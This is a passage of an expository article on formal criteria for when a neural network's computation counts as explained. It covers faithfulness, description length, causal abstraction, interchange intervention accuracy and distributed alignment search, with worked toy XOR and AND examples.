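# Formal criteria for when a neural network's computation counts as explained

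## What a criterion of explanation has to decide

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the translation of a network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand. That definition doesn't specify when a translation is good enough. Researchers have proposed several exact tests for this, including causal abstraction, recovered loss, description length, proof and heuristic argument.

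*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses two explanations of how a small network carries out multiplication in a mathematical group. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues gave one in 2023, and Dashiell Stander and colleagues gave the other in 2024. Both looked valid, but the mechanisms they proposed contradict each other. Without a criterion for judging explanations, a researcher can only suspend judgement or choose between them by preference.

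### Networks, losses and interventions

A neural network is a graph of simple calculations. Each node, or neuron, takes numbers from earlier nodes, multiplies each by a number attached to the connection (a weight), adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers that the nodes compute change with every input, and these are the activations. A large language model has billions of weights, but a network with two inputs and two inner nodes already shows most of the difficulty. Let the inputs *a* and *b* each be 0 or 1, and let

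h₁ = max(0, a + b)
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or".

A loss is a number for how wrong an output is. The loss of a network *f* is usually an average over an input distribution D, meaning a stated set of inputs with stated frequencies:

L = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Here *y* is the right answer for input *x*, and ℓ is the penalty for a single mistake. For a language model, the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word that actually came next. Squared error is enough for the toy network, whose loss is zero.

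The choice of input distribution can greatly change an explanation's loss. Suppose someone replaces the toy network with the rule "output 1 if either input is 1". The rule fails only on the input (1,1). If all four inputs are equally common, its loss is 0.25. If (1,1) occurs once in a thousand cases, its loss is 0.001, even though the rule makes the same error on (1,1).

An intervention overwrites an activation during a run so that the experimenter can see how the output changes. On the input (1,1), the node h₂ has the value 1. Setting it to 0 changes the output from 0 to 2, so h₂ has a causal effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a network may not use a fact that an experimenter can read off its activations, and that an intervention can show that a component matters without establishing what it does.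 In language models, when experimenters remove attention heads (components that carry information between positions in a text), later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input, so the measured effect also depends on the rest of the network.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Each node in the toy network has one clear role, but a single neuron in a real network often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers work with features instead of neurons. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka formally define a feature as a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. A circuit is a set of nodes and connections in the network's graph that carries out a particular task.

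Researchers commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that takes an activation vector *x* and computes a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of entries from a learned dictionary: x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … Each entry *d* is a candidate feature, and researchers label it by looking at the inputs that activate it. They grade the result by how close x̂ is to *x*, or by how well the original network performs when x̂ replaces *x*.

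Features can score well without being the right ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that training a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and combine linearly. Hu and colleagues add that the decomposition is not unique, and that separately trained autoencoders can disagree on individual features while agreeing on the larger subspaces those features span.

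### What "explained" leaves open

Someone who says that a computation "is explained" has yet to say what was explained, in what form, and how well.

Even for the toy network, there are several things to explain. One could ask about a single output, such as why it outputs 0 on the input (1,1), or about behaviour on a distribution, such as why it computes exclusive or across all four inputs. One could also ask why its average loss has the value it has, or whether its output can ever exceed 1. The last question calls for a guarantee, which we can get here by checking all four inputs, but nobody can check every input to a language model. An answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. For example, the rule with a loss of 0.001 accounts for nearly all of the network's average performance but gives the wrong output on (1,1).

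The form of the explanation is just as open. It might be a circuit, a list of labelled features, a short program or a proof. Hu and colleagues recommend treating this choice as a hypothesis to test. They have evidence that it matters, because the algorithm a circuit implements can stay much the same across training and model scale while the components that implement it change. An explanation that states the algorithm would then still be accurate after one that names the components had gone out of date.

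As for the score, Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that someone also has to choose a metric for precision. In their view, the right level of precision depends on the use. A rough account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but guarantees about a safety-critical system require a much finer one. This seems right, but it also means that saying an explanation "passes" is not very informative without the metric, the threshold and the purpose they were chosen for.

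### Two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two senses in which people call an explanation faithful. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. They define an explanation E as explanatorily faithful to a model M over a distribution D to the extent that the intermediate values sᵢ it gives at each layer *i* closely match M's activations xᵢ on inputs from D.

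One explanation of the toy network is that it works out whether at least one input is 1 (OR), works out whether both are (AND), and subtracts the second result from the first. Another is that it counts the ones and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Network's output | OR | AND | OR − AND | Count of ones | Count − 2 × AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
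| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both explanations predict every output correctly, so both are behaviourally faithful. Only the counting explanation matches the network's internal values, because on input (1,1) the node h₁ has the value 2, while OR gives 1.

A defender of the OR explanation could reply that the values 1 and 2 both stand for "true", so the activations match. An intervention still distinguishes the two explanations. If we set h₂ to 0 on the input (1,1), and set AND to 0 in each explanation, the network and the counting explanation both output 2, but the OR explanation outputs 1. The reply does reveal a gap in the definition, because "closely match" has no meaning until someone specifies which activations stand for which step and how freely that correspondence may be chosen.

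Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adopt the same distinction and find a different weakness in it. The definition compares explanation and network layer by layer, but layers may not be the natural units. An engineer can often spread one layer's work over several layers or combine several into one, and researchers have found circuits that run across layers. Gauderis et al. conclude that the units should be functional parts, wherever they are in the architecture.

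Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science for how we could know that an explanation has the stronger kind of faithfulness. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations also behave as it predicts under intervention, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong about the mechanism. They name Neel Nanda and colleagues' 2023 account of modular arithmetic in a small network as one that could count as faithful in this sense, and they concede that some other published explanations do worse layer by layer. They also concede that the statistical tests in use may be much too weak to support the conclusion. The argument is strong only when the predictions are detailed and could easily have failed.

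### Two trivial explanations

Explanatory faithfulness rules out an account that matches the network's outputs by luck, but it does not rule out a copy of the network. A full list of the weights, or a record of every step of the calculation on a given input, contains or determines every intermediate value exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the step-by-step record the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives output *y* on input *x*. It satisfies their definition of a valid mechanistic explanation, under which an account must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace causes step by step and make testable predictions. In *Evaluating Explanations* they grade it against a longer list of virtues. It does very well on accuracy and precision, but it fails on simplicity, because it compresses nothing, and it yields no new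 predictions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about theories in general, using the old image of a map so detailed that it is as large as the territory and useless for finding the way.

The opposite failure is a one-line summary, which can be false, like "Output 1 if either input is 1", or true but uninformative. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of describing a component as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component of every network and so doesn't help explain any particular one.

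A criterion has to reward both accuracy and brevity, because accuracy alone favors a copy of the network and brevity alone favors a slogan. The usual measure of brevity is description length, the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to communicate something under a code that sender and receiver have agreed on beforehand. An efficient code gives short strings to likely messages, and a message with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits.

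A function of 20 binary inputs that outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd, and 0 otherwise, has 2²⁰ possible input combinations, so a complete table of its outputs takes 1,048,576 bits. The sentence "Output 1 if the number of ones is odd" has 37 characters and takes 296 bits at eight bits per character, provided that the receiver reads English. The rule "always output 0" is shorter but wrong for half of the input combinations, and listing the exceptions takes about a million bits unless the list is compressed using the pattern. If we add the length of each explanation to the length of the corrections it needs, the table and the "always output 0" rule each total about a million bits, compared with 296 for the real explanation.

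Gauderis and colleagues write this sum as

description length of the behaviour = complexity of the explanation + bits needed to correct it

Because the network is fully known, they prefer to fix a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that reaches it, rather than simply minimise the total. The user sets that minimum, so the criterion doesn't settle how faithful an explanation has to be.

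Ayonrinde and Jaburi list two measures of simplicity besides bits, the number of entities an explanation posits and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that different measures may rank the same explanations differently. Compression is also different from understanding, since a zip file of the weights is exact and may be smaller than the original, but nobody learns how the network works by reading it.

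### No shared definition so far

Simon and colleagues (2026) report that the mechanistic interpretability community "does not yet share a formal definition" of a mechanistic description. They find that it relies instead on the working assumptions that activations encode the variables of a computation, that layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can at least partly describe. Their ten open directions include the question of how to define a feature.

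Simon and colleagues mostly study how networks train, but researchers who work on interpretability report much the same. Gauderis and colleagues write that the objective of interpreting a network is rarely specified, and that without a formal framework nobody can objectively verify or compare explanations. Hu and colleagues write that a general logic for getting from experimental findings to formal claims about mechanisms "remains missing". In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a long survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving and propose their own evaluation framework. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists what counts as an explanation, and at what level of abstraction, among the unresolved questions.

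Several exact definitions exist, but none has won general acceptance. Simon and colleagues mention one as an exception, a causal framing by Atticus Geiger and colleagues known as causal abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction's definition gives only a yes or a no, while explanations vary in quality and completeness.

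## Causal abstraction: agreement with a simpler algorithm under intervention

Causal abstraction defines exactly what it means for an explanation of a neural network to be faithful. Researchers specify which activations stand for each step of the explanation, then test that correspondence with interventions. The explanation is faithful if overwriting a value inside the network always has the same effect as overwriting the corresponding value in the explanation.

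### Causal models and alignment maps

The test needs the network and the explanation in the same form, so *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) represents both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is already a causal model, with nodes as variables and weighted sums as mechanisms. The variables in the toy network for exclusive or are *a*, *b*, h₁, h₂ and the output. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant.

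The explanation is a second causal model, called the high-level model, which usually has far fewer variables than the network. An alignment map assigns a group of network nodes to each high-level variable, with no node in more than one group, and gives each group a function that turns its activations into a value of that variable. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment map amounts to three operations: leaving out the nodes that belong to no group, merging the nodes in each group into one variable, and merging values that correspond to the same high-level value.

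Let N be the network and H the high-level model. The alignment map gives us a function τ, which translates a complete state of the network into a state of H, and a function ω, which translates interventions on the network into interventions on H. Then H is a causal abstraction of N under that alignment map if, for every intervention *i* that ω can translate,

τ( run(Nᵢ) ) = run( H_ω(i) )

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the high-level model with it. The two results must be the same.

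In the exclusive-or network, this requirement can rule out the explanation "OR minus AND" even though it agrees with the network on every ordinary run. Suppose the map aligns OR with h₁ and AND with h₂, and counts both 1 and 2 in h₁ as "true". On the input (1,1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1. Setting h₁ to 1 changes the network's output from 0 to 1 − 2 = −1. In the high-level model, the same intervention sets OR to "true", which it already was, so the output stays at 0. The map merges two values of h₁ that affect the network's output differently, so OR minus AND is not a causal abstraction under this map.

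The counting explanation satisfies the definition of causal abstraction, but only because it has the same variables and mechanisms as the network under different names. Every network is a causal abstraction of itself, so the definition does not exclude a complete copy of the network.

### From cholesterol to neural networks

Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues on when two causal models of the same system are consistent. Their motivating example was total cholesterol and heart disease. Experiments appeared to show that higher total cholesterol both raised and lowered the risk. Total cholesterol includes LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently, so "raise total cholesterol" could mean several interventions with different results. No single mechanism from total cholesterol to heart disease could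 be right for all of them. Rubenstein and colleagues defined a condition, called an exact transformation, that a coarser model must meet to avoid this problem. The equation above is a specific form of that condition.

In a 2019 paper, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern turned this into a theory of abstraction. They gave a series of increasingly strict definitions, including one in which each high-level variable summarises its own cluster of low-level variables. With Frederick Eberhardt, they then defined what it means for a high-level model to be approximately right.

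Atticus Geiger and his collaborators applied the theory to neural networks, first in experiments on language models in 2020 and then more formally in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The theory suits networks unusually well because an experimenter can set any node to an exact value and rerun the network as often as computing resources allow, which nobody can do with a variable in the weather or the economy.

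### Swapping one value in a sum

The definition covers every intervention that ω can translate, and most arbitrary numbers written into a node would have no translation. Geiger and his collaborators therefore mostly use interchange interventions, which write in a value that the network computed on another input. Many researchers call this activation patching.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and we hypothesize that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, *S*, which the alignment map pairs with some node *h* in the network. A single test goes as follows.

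1. Run the network on a base input, (1,2,3). If the hypothesis is right, S is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4,5,6), and record the value of *h*. Here S should be 9.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite *h* with the recorded value and let the run continue.
4. Do the same in the high-level model. S is now 9 and *c* is still 3, so the predicted output is 12.

If the network also outputs 12, the result agrees with the hypothesis. An output of 6 would suggest that the rest of the network ignores *h*, and 15 would suggest that *h* already contains the full sum.

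One success is weak evidence, though, and this pair of inputs is a poor test. If *h* stored b + c, with *a* stored elsewhere, the swap would put 5 + 6 = 11 into *h* and the network would add 1, again giving 12. Changing the source to (4,5,7) distinguishes the two cases.

| What the swapped part holds | Output with source (4,5,6) | Output with source (4,5,7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b (the hypothesis) | 12 | 12 |
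| a value the network never uses | 6 | 6 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 9 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| *a* and *b* in two separate nodes, both swapped | 12 | 12 |

The last row is harder to deal with. A network might keep *a* and *b* in two separate nodes and add all three numbers at the end, without ever computing *a* + *b*. If the alignment map pairs S with both nodes together and translates their activations by adding them, every swap with every pair of inputs agrees with the hypothesis. The equation holds exactly, although the addition happens in the map and not in that part of the network. We can detect this only by testing a more detailed high-level model in which *a* and *b* have their own variables. Swapping just the first node gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, which shows that the supposed S has parts.

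### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks seldom pass every swap, so researchers report the share that they pass. Geiger and colleagues credit *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) with proposing this measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a single variable S aligned with a group of nodes Z, it is

IIA = E₍ₓ,ₓ′₎∼P [ 1{ τ( N(x; Z ← Z(x′)) ) = H(x; S ← S(x′)) } ]

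*x* is the base input, *x′* is the source input, and P is the distribution from which the experimenter draws the pairs. Z(x′) and S(x′) are the values of the nodes and the variable on the source input. The indicator 1{…} compares only the final outputs, and equals 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, which measures only behavioural faithfulness.

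A small network shows how the score can mislead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use one that computes logical AND. Its inputs *p* and *q* are each 0 or 1, and, to two decimal places,

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
output = "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8, otherwise "false"

The network gives the correct output on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that it stores *p* in one place and *q* in another, then checks that both are 1. The obvious alignment map pairs *p* with h₁ and *q* with h₂. To test this, we run the network on the base input (0,1) but replace h₁ with its value from the source input (1,1). The corresponding swap in the high-level model gives p = 1 and q = 1, so the model outputs "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, for a total of 1.54, and the output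 is "false".

That is the only failure among the 16 pairs of base and source when h₁ is swapped, which gives an IIA of about 94%. But AND is usually false, so in 12 of the 16 pairs the swap doesn't change the high-level output. In the other four, where the hypothesis predicts a change, the network's output matches the prediction three times. Swapping a node that the network never used would score 75%, and an IIA score means little without this kind of baseline. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* dealt with this problem by calculating its success rates only from swaps that changed the output label.

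A score of 94% means that the hypothesis, as an exact claim about that alignment map, is wrong somewhere, and that the error rarely showed up in the swaps chosen for the test. It is not the share of the computation that the hypothesis explains. The algorithm may be wrong, or it may be right but paired with the wrong nodes, as in the AND network. The network might also follow the algorithm on only some kinds of input, or make mistakes that the algorithm doesn't. We can't tell from the score alone which of these is the cause.

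Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of a family of graded measures of faithfulness, which answers the complaint that causal abstraction only gives a yes or a no. To build such a measure, a researcher chooses how to compare a network state with a high-level state, which interventions to sample and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. IIA counts two states as similar if their outputs agree, and takes the average. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern took the largest discrepancy instead. By that standard the AND network fails completely under the obvious map, because on one swap its output is the opposite of the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice of measure to the user, and suggest that safety applications might need perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input and less on others. Because IIA is an average, it can hide failures on the few inputs that matter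 most for safety.

A perfect score is stronger evidence, but researchers can check it exhaustively only on small networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) interprets an IIA of 1 on all variables as meaning that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that is small enough to check this directly. It decides whether two pairs of shapes show the same relation. With three shapes in four positions there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable, and 531,441 for swapping two variables from two different sources. They supply code that verifies the result. On a language model, researchers can test only a sample of the possible interventions.

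Swaps can also put a network into a state that no input produces. In the exclusive-or network, (h₁, h₂) is always (0,0), (1,0) or (2,1). Swapping h₂ from the input (0,1) into a run on (1,1) gives (2,0) and an output of 2, which the network never produces otherwise. Both values occur on ordinary inputs, but never together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about such states. They are a concern for anyone studying how a network normally behaves, because the experiment may be testing states the network never enters on its own.

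### Distributed alignment search

The AND network spreads each of the values *p* and *q* over both nodes. The formulas for h₁ and h₂ rotate the point (p,q) by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates, y₁ = p and y₂ = q. We can repeat the failed test with these coordinates. The base (0,1) has y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 1, and the source (1,1) has y₁ = 1. Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's gives (1,1), and rotating forward gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The total is 1.88, so the output is "true", as the hypothesis predicts. All 16 swaps now agree with the hypothesis for each variable.

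Here we could read the angle off the weights. In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, and Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it. Earlier work had to try out groups of neurons one after another, and it assumed that each variable had neurons of its own. DAS takes the activation vector **h** at some chosen place in the network and computes

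**z** = Q**h**

where Q is an orthogonal matrix, which means that it rotates (and possibly reflects) the space without stretching it. The researcher reserves some coordinates of **z** for each high-level variable. A swap copies those coordinates from the source run into the base run, leaves the other coordinates alone, and applies the inverse of Q to return to ordinary activations. The network then finishes its run.

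At first Q is arbitrary and the swaps mostly give the wrong outputs. The high-level model supplies the right output for every swap, so the researcher can measure the error and adjust Q by gradient descent, the same step-by-step procedure that people use to train networks. The network's own weights stay fixed, because DAS is meant to find structure that is already there. (*Inducing Causal Structure* did the reverse. It fixed the alignment and trained the network until it behaved like the high-level model.)

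Some coordinates need not belong to any variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. To choose how many coordinates to reserve for each variable, *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) runs separate searches with different sizes, keeps the best, and then scores the result on swaps not used in training. Scoring on unused swaps is essential because Q may contain many thousands of adjustable numbers and could fit the training swaps without locating anything that the network generally uses.

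Rotations are also restrictive. If a network stores a variable along a curve or in a more tangled form, no rotation will isolate it, so DAS can score low even though the variable is there. Researchers have found such forms in small networks. Allowing more kinds of map weakens the test, however. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, almost any algorithm can pass if the map is unrestricted.

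### Experiments on trained networks

The first interchange interventions by Geiger's group tested BERT, an early language model from Google. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts gave it pairs of sentences identical except for one word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. The model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second. Their high-level algorithm, INFER, had a variable for the relation between the two words. They considered 36 places where BERT might store that relation: the activation vectors at three positions in the text across twelve layers. To limit computation, they tried randomly chosen swaps at each place, then concentrated on the most promising one, the third-layer vector at the position of the second sentence's differing word.

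BERT did not follow INFER on the whole dataset, but a greedy search found four large subsets of examples on which swaps at that place had the effects INFER predicted. Because the search chose these subsets for their agreement with the hypothesis, that agreement is weaker evidence than it would be on a set fixed in advance.

DAS produced cleaner results three years later. Geiger and colleagues trained a small feed-forward network on a task that psychologists use to test reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the right answer is "true" if the pairs (*w*, *x*) and (*y*, *z*) are both equal or both unequal. The network solved the task perfectly. They hypothesized that it computes whether *w* = *x* and whether *y* = *z*, then compares the two results. DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100%. Geiger and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained language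 model on the word-relation task and again found a perfect alignment, with a variable for whether one word entails the other.

The two perfect scores came from different mechanisms. In the language model, Geiger and colleagues found that the part of the activations that seemed to hold the entailment relation split into one representation of the first word and one of the second. At that point the model was still carrying the two words separately, like the network in the table that carried *a* and *b*, and had not computed the relation. They could not split the variables this way in the equality network, so that network seemed to have computed the two comparisons and discarded the identities of the objects. I find this the most instructive result in the early work because it shows that a description can score 100% and still be wrong about when the computation happens, and that a further test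 of the same kind can reveal the mistake.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with about seven billion weights. This version, called Boundless DAS, replaced the manual search over subspace sizes with a learned mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that determines how much each rotated coordinate takes part in the swap. The computation needed for the search no longer depends on the number of dimensions, only on the number of high-level variables. Alpaca's task was to judge whether a price falls between two bounds. According to Zhang, the search located true-or-false variables of the proposed algorithm in Alpaca's activations, and the alignment held when the inputs and the surrounding text varied.

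*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues that used such alignments for prediction. Using only linear maps, the study found that locating causal variables helps to predict how a model will behave on variants of a task where other prediction methods can fail. In the price task, for example, the amounts might appear in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Roughly speaking, the models answer correctly when they have fitted the unfamiliar input into the algorithm they already use. This is better evidence than a high IIA on familiar inputs, because it tests the explanation on cases that nobody used to build it. However, Geiger, Harding and Icard don't report how large the effect is, so we can't tell from their account how reliable the predictions are.

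### Other methods restated as causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* that most methods in mechanistic interpretability already test claims of this form, usually with a very simple high-level model. They restate about a dozen of these methods in terms of causal abstraction.

The simplest case is a purely behavioural explanation, which describes a network using only its inputs and outputs. Its high-level model has two variables, an input and the output it causes. One example is LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input. Two networks that behave identically get the same LIME explanation, even if their mechanisms differ.

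Activation patching adds an intermediate variable to the high-level model, making it a chain, X → Z → Y. Researchers patch a set of neurons, represented by Z, to test whether they carry the effect of changing one input into another. If X affects Y only through Z, those neurons carry the whole effect. Path patching, which targets the connection between two components, is a nested version in which the value written into a node comes from a run that itself includes an intervention.

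In circuit analysis, a researcher claims that a small set of connections is enough to produce some behaviour, and tests this by cutting or overwriting all the others. The high-level model for this claim has three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the other connections are cut. The model's output is the same as the network's when the switch is off, and is only the behaviour in question when the switch is on. The circuit claim is true exactly when this model is an abstraction of the network. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test that also resamples activations inside the circuit, fits the same three-variable model.

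Written as a causal abstraction, a circuit claim is quite weak, because the high-level model has a variable for whether the rest of the network is present but none for anything the circuit computes. Geiger and colleagues likewise point out that removing a concept from a network's activations can show whether the network uses the concept but not how.

If a sparse autoencoder reconstructed activations perfectly, encoding them as features and decoding them back would be a change of coordinates, like the rotation in DAS, and a researcher could swap a feature from one run into another as if it were a neuron. In practice the reconstruction is never perfect, so the features belong to an approximation of the network. The autoencoder also learns its features without a hypothesis about an algorithm, so a researcher still has to match features to high-level variables and test the match.

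Successful interchange interventions give a researcher a way to control the model, but control doesn't show that the researcher has found how the model works. Restating activation steering, where researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in terms of causal abstraction makes this clear. Steering can change behaviour by moving activations along a direction that has the same value for every possible input. Swapping that value between inputs would never change anything, so the direction plays no part in distinguishing one input from another.

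Describing all these methods in one language makes the claims based on them easier to compare, but no better supported. Because the framework covers both a two-variable chain and a full algorithm, it also gives little guidance on which of them would count as an explanation. Zhang makes a related criticism, that the theory mostly formalises existing methods and is largely about equivalence between models and less about true abstraction.

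### Whether implementing an algorithm is enough

Philosophers have asked for decades what it takes for a physical system such as a brain to carry out a computation. An early answer was that the system's sequence of states must map onto the computation's. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a precise statement of that requirement.

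On their view, to explain something causally is to identify what makes a difference to it, so that we can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and could in principle control it. They take a computational explanation to be a causal explanation in which an algorithm specifies the relevant causes. The system implements the algorithm if, after a suitable change of coordinates, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system. They call this abstraction-under-translation. The rotation in DAS is one such change of coordinates, and whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which changes we allow. Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny that computational explanation is causal.

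The paper tests its account on a circuit that seems to be a counterexample. The algorithm is the same as before: it checks whether the first pair of objects is the same (B₁) and whether the second pair is the same (B₂), then compares the two results. The circuit has two inner variables. D₁ records whether the first pair is the same, and D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. The output copies D₂, so D₁ has no effect on it. Most people would say that this circuit doesn't use the algorithm. But if we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ have the same value", every state of the circuit corresponds to exactly one state of the algorithm. We can even intervene on B₁, setting it to "same" by holding D₁ at 1 and rebuilding D₂ so that it compares only the second pair.

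Geiger and colleagues accept the consequence. If we allow changes of coordinates as contrived as this one, the circuit implements the algorithm, because the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every such intervention. They attribute the discomfort to our standards for a good explanation, which they think implementation alone doesn't meet, so they don't claim that finding a causal abstraction is all there is to explaining a computation. They think it would be nearly enough if we only wanted to understand one fixed set of inputs and outputs of one system at one moment. But we almost always want to use a small sample of what a system does to predict what it will do elsewhere, or after further training, on tasks that nobody has defined precisely.

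They give the example of a child who learns the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the general algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, they should also manage the task with arrows. Failure would show that the supposed variable for "same" represented something narrower. We have no reason to expect the contrived circuit to succeed on new objects, since nothing in how it works corresponds to comparing the second pair. They argue that, for prediction, the algorithm's variables should correspond to things native to how the system works, and this depends in part on how the system learned.

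Their discussion of errors also affects how we should interpret imperfect scores. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that it treats one unequal pair as equal and so gives a wrong answer. A second algorithm with that exception built in would fit the network exactly, so by the strict definition the network implements the second algorithm and not the first. But then the network has made no error, because it did what its algorithm prescribes. To say that it misrepresented the pair, we have to prefer the simpler and slightly less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may also predict better. If so, the explanation with the highest interchange intervention accuracy is not always the best one, and choosing between explanations requires a measure of simplicity that causal abstraction doesn't provide.

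## How much freedom the alignment map may have

A causal-abstraction test relies on an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any algorithm can pass the test if any map is allowed, so we would learn nothing about the network from a perfect score. But a test that allows only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS, may miss variables that the network stores in some other way.

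### The theorem

The alignment map in the theorem turns each layer's activation vector into an equally long list of new coordinates. It must be reversible, so that an experimenter can swap coordinates between runs and convert the result back into activations. The theorem covers only interchange interventions, including swaps of values computed after earlier swaps. It rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and digital images.
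2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough for each variable of the algorithm to have its own coordinate, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
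5. The network solves the task on every input.

Given these, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network under some alignment map.

The second and third assumptions are the most open to doubt. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely satisfy the second when their weights are random and their arithmetic is exact. They also tested 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail in theory for a model with a very large vocabulary, but earlier work suggests that language models can produce all their outputs in practice.

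The proof uses the fact that there are far more real numbers than inputs. The map can therefore give every activation vector a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the whole vector, and so is enough to work out any variable of the algorithm. When experimenters swap coordinates between two runs, they usually get a mixed code that no ordinary run produces. The map can convert that code into any activation vector not already in use, so it is defined to produce one that makes the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer.

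The small AND network from the previous section computes h₁ and h₂ from the inputs *p* and *q*, and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8. Another algorithm for AND first works out *E*, whether *p* and *q* are equal, and then outputs "true" if *E* holds and *p* is 1. No part of the network computes *E*, but we can still build an alignment map that makes this algorithm pass.

| Input (p,q) | Activations (h₁,h₂) | Code | *E*, read from the first number |
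|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0, 0) | (1,1) | equal |
| (0,1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | (2,2) | unequal |
| (1,0) | (0.94, 0.34) | (3,3) | unequal |
| (1,1) | (0.60, 1.28) | (4,4) | equal |

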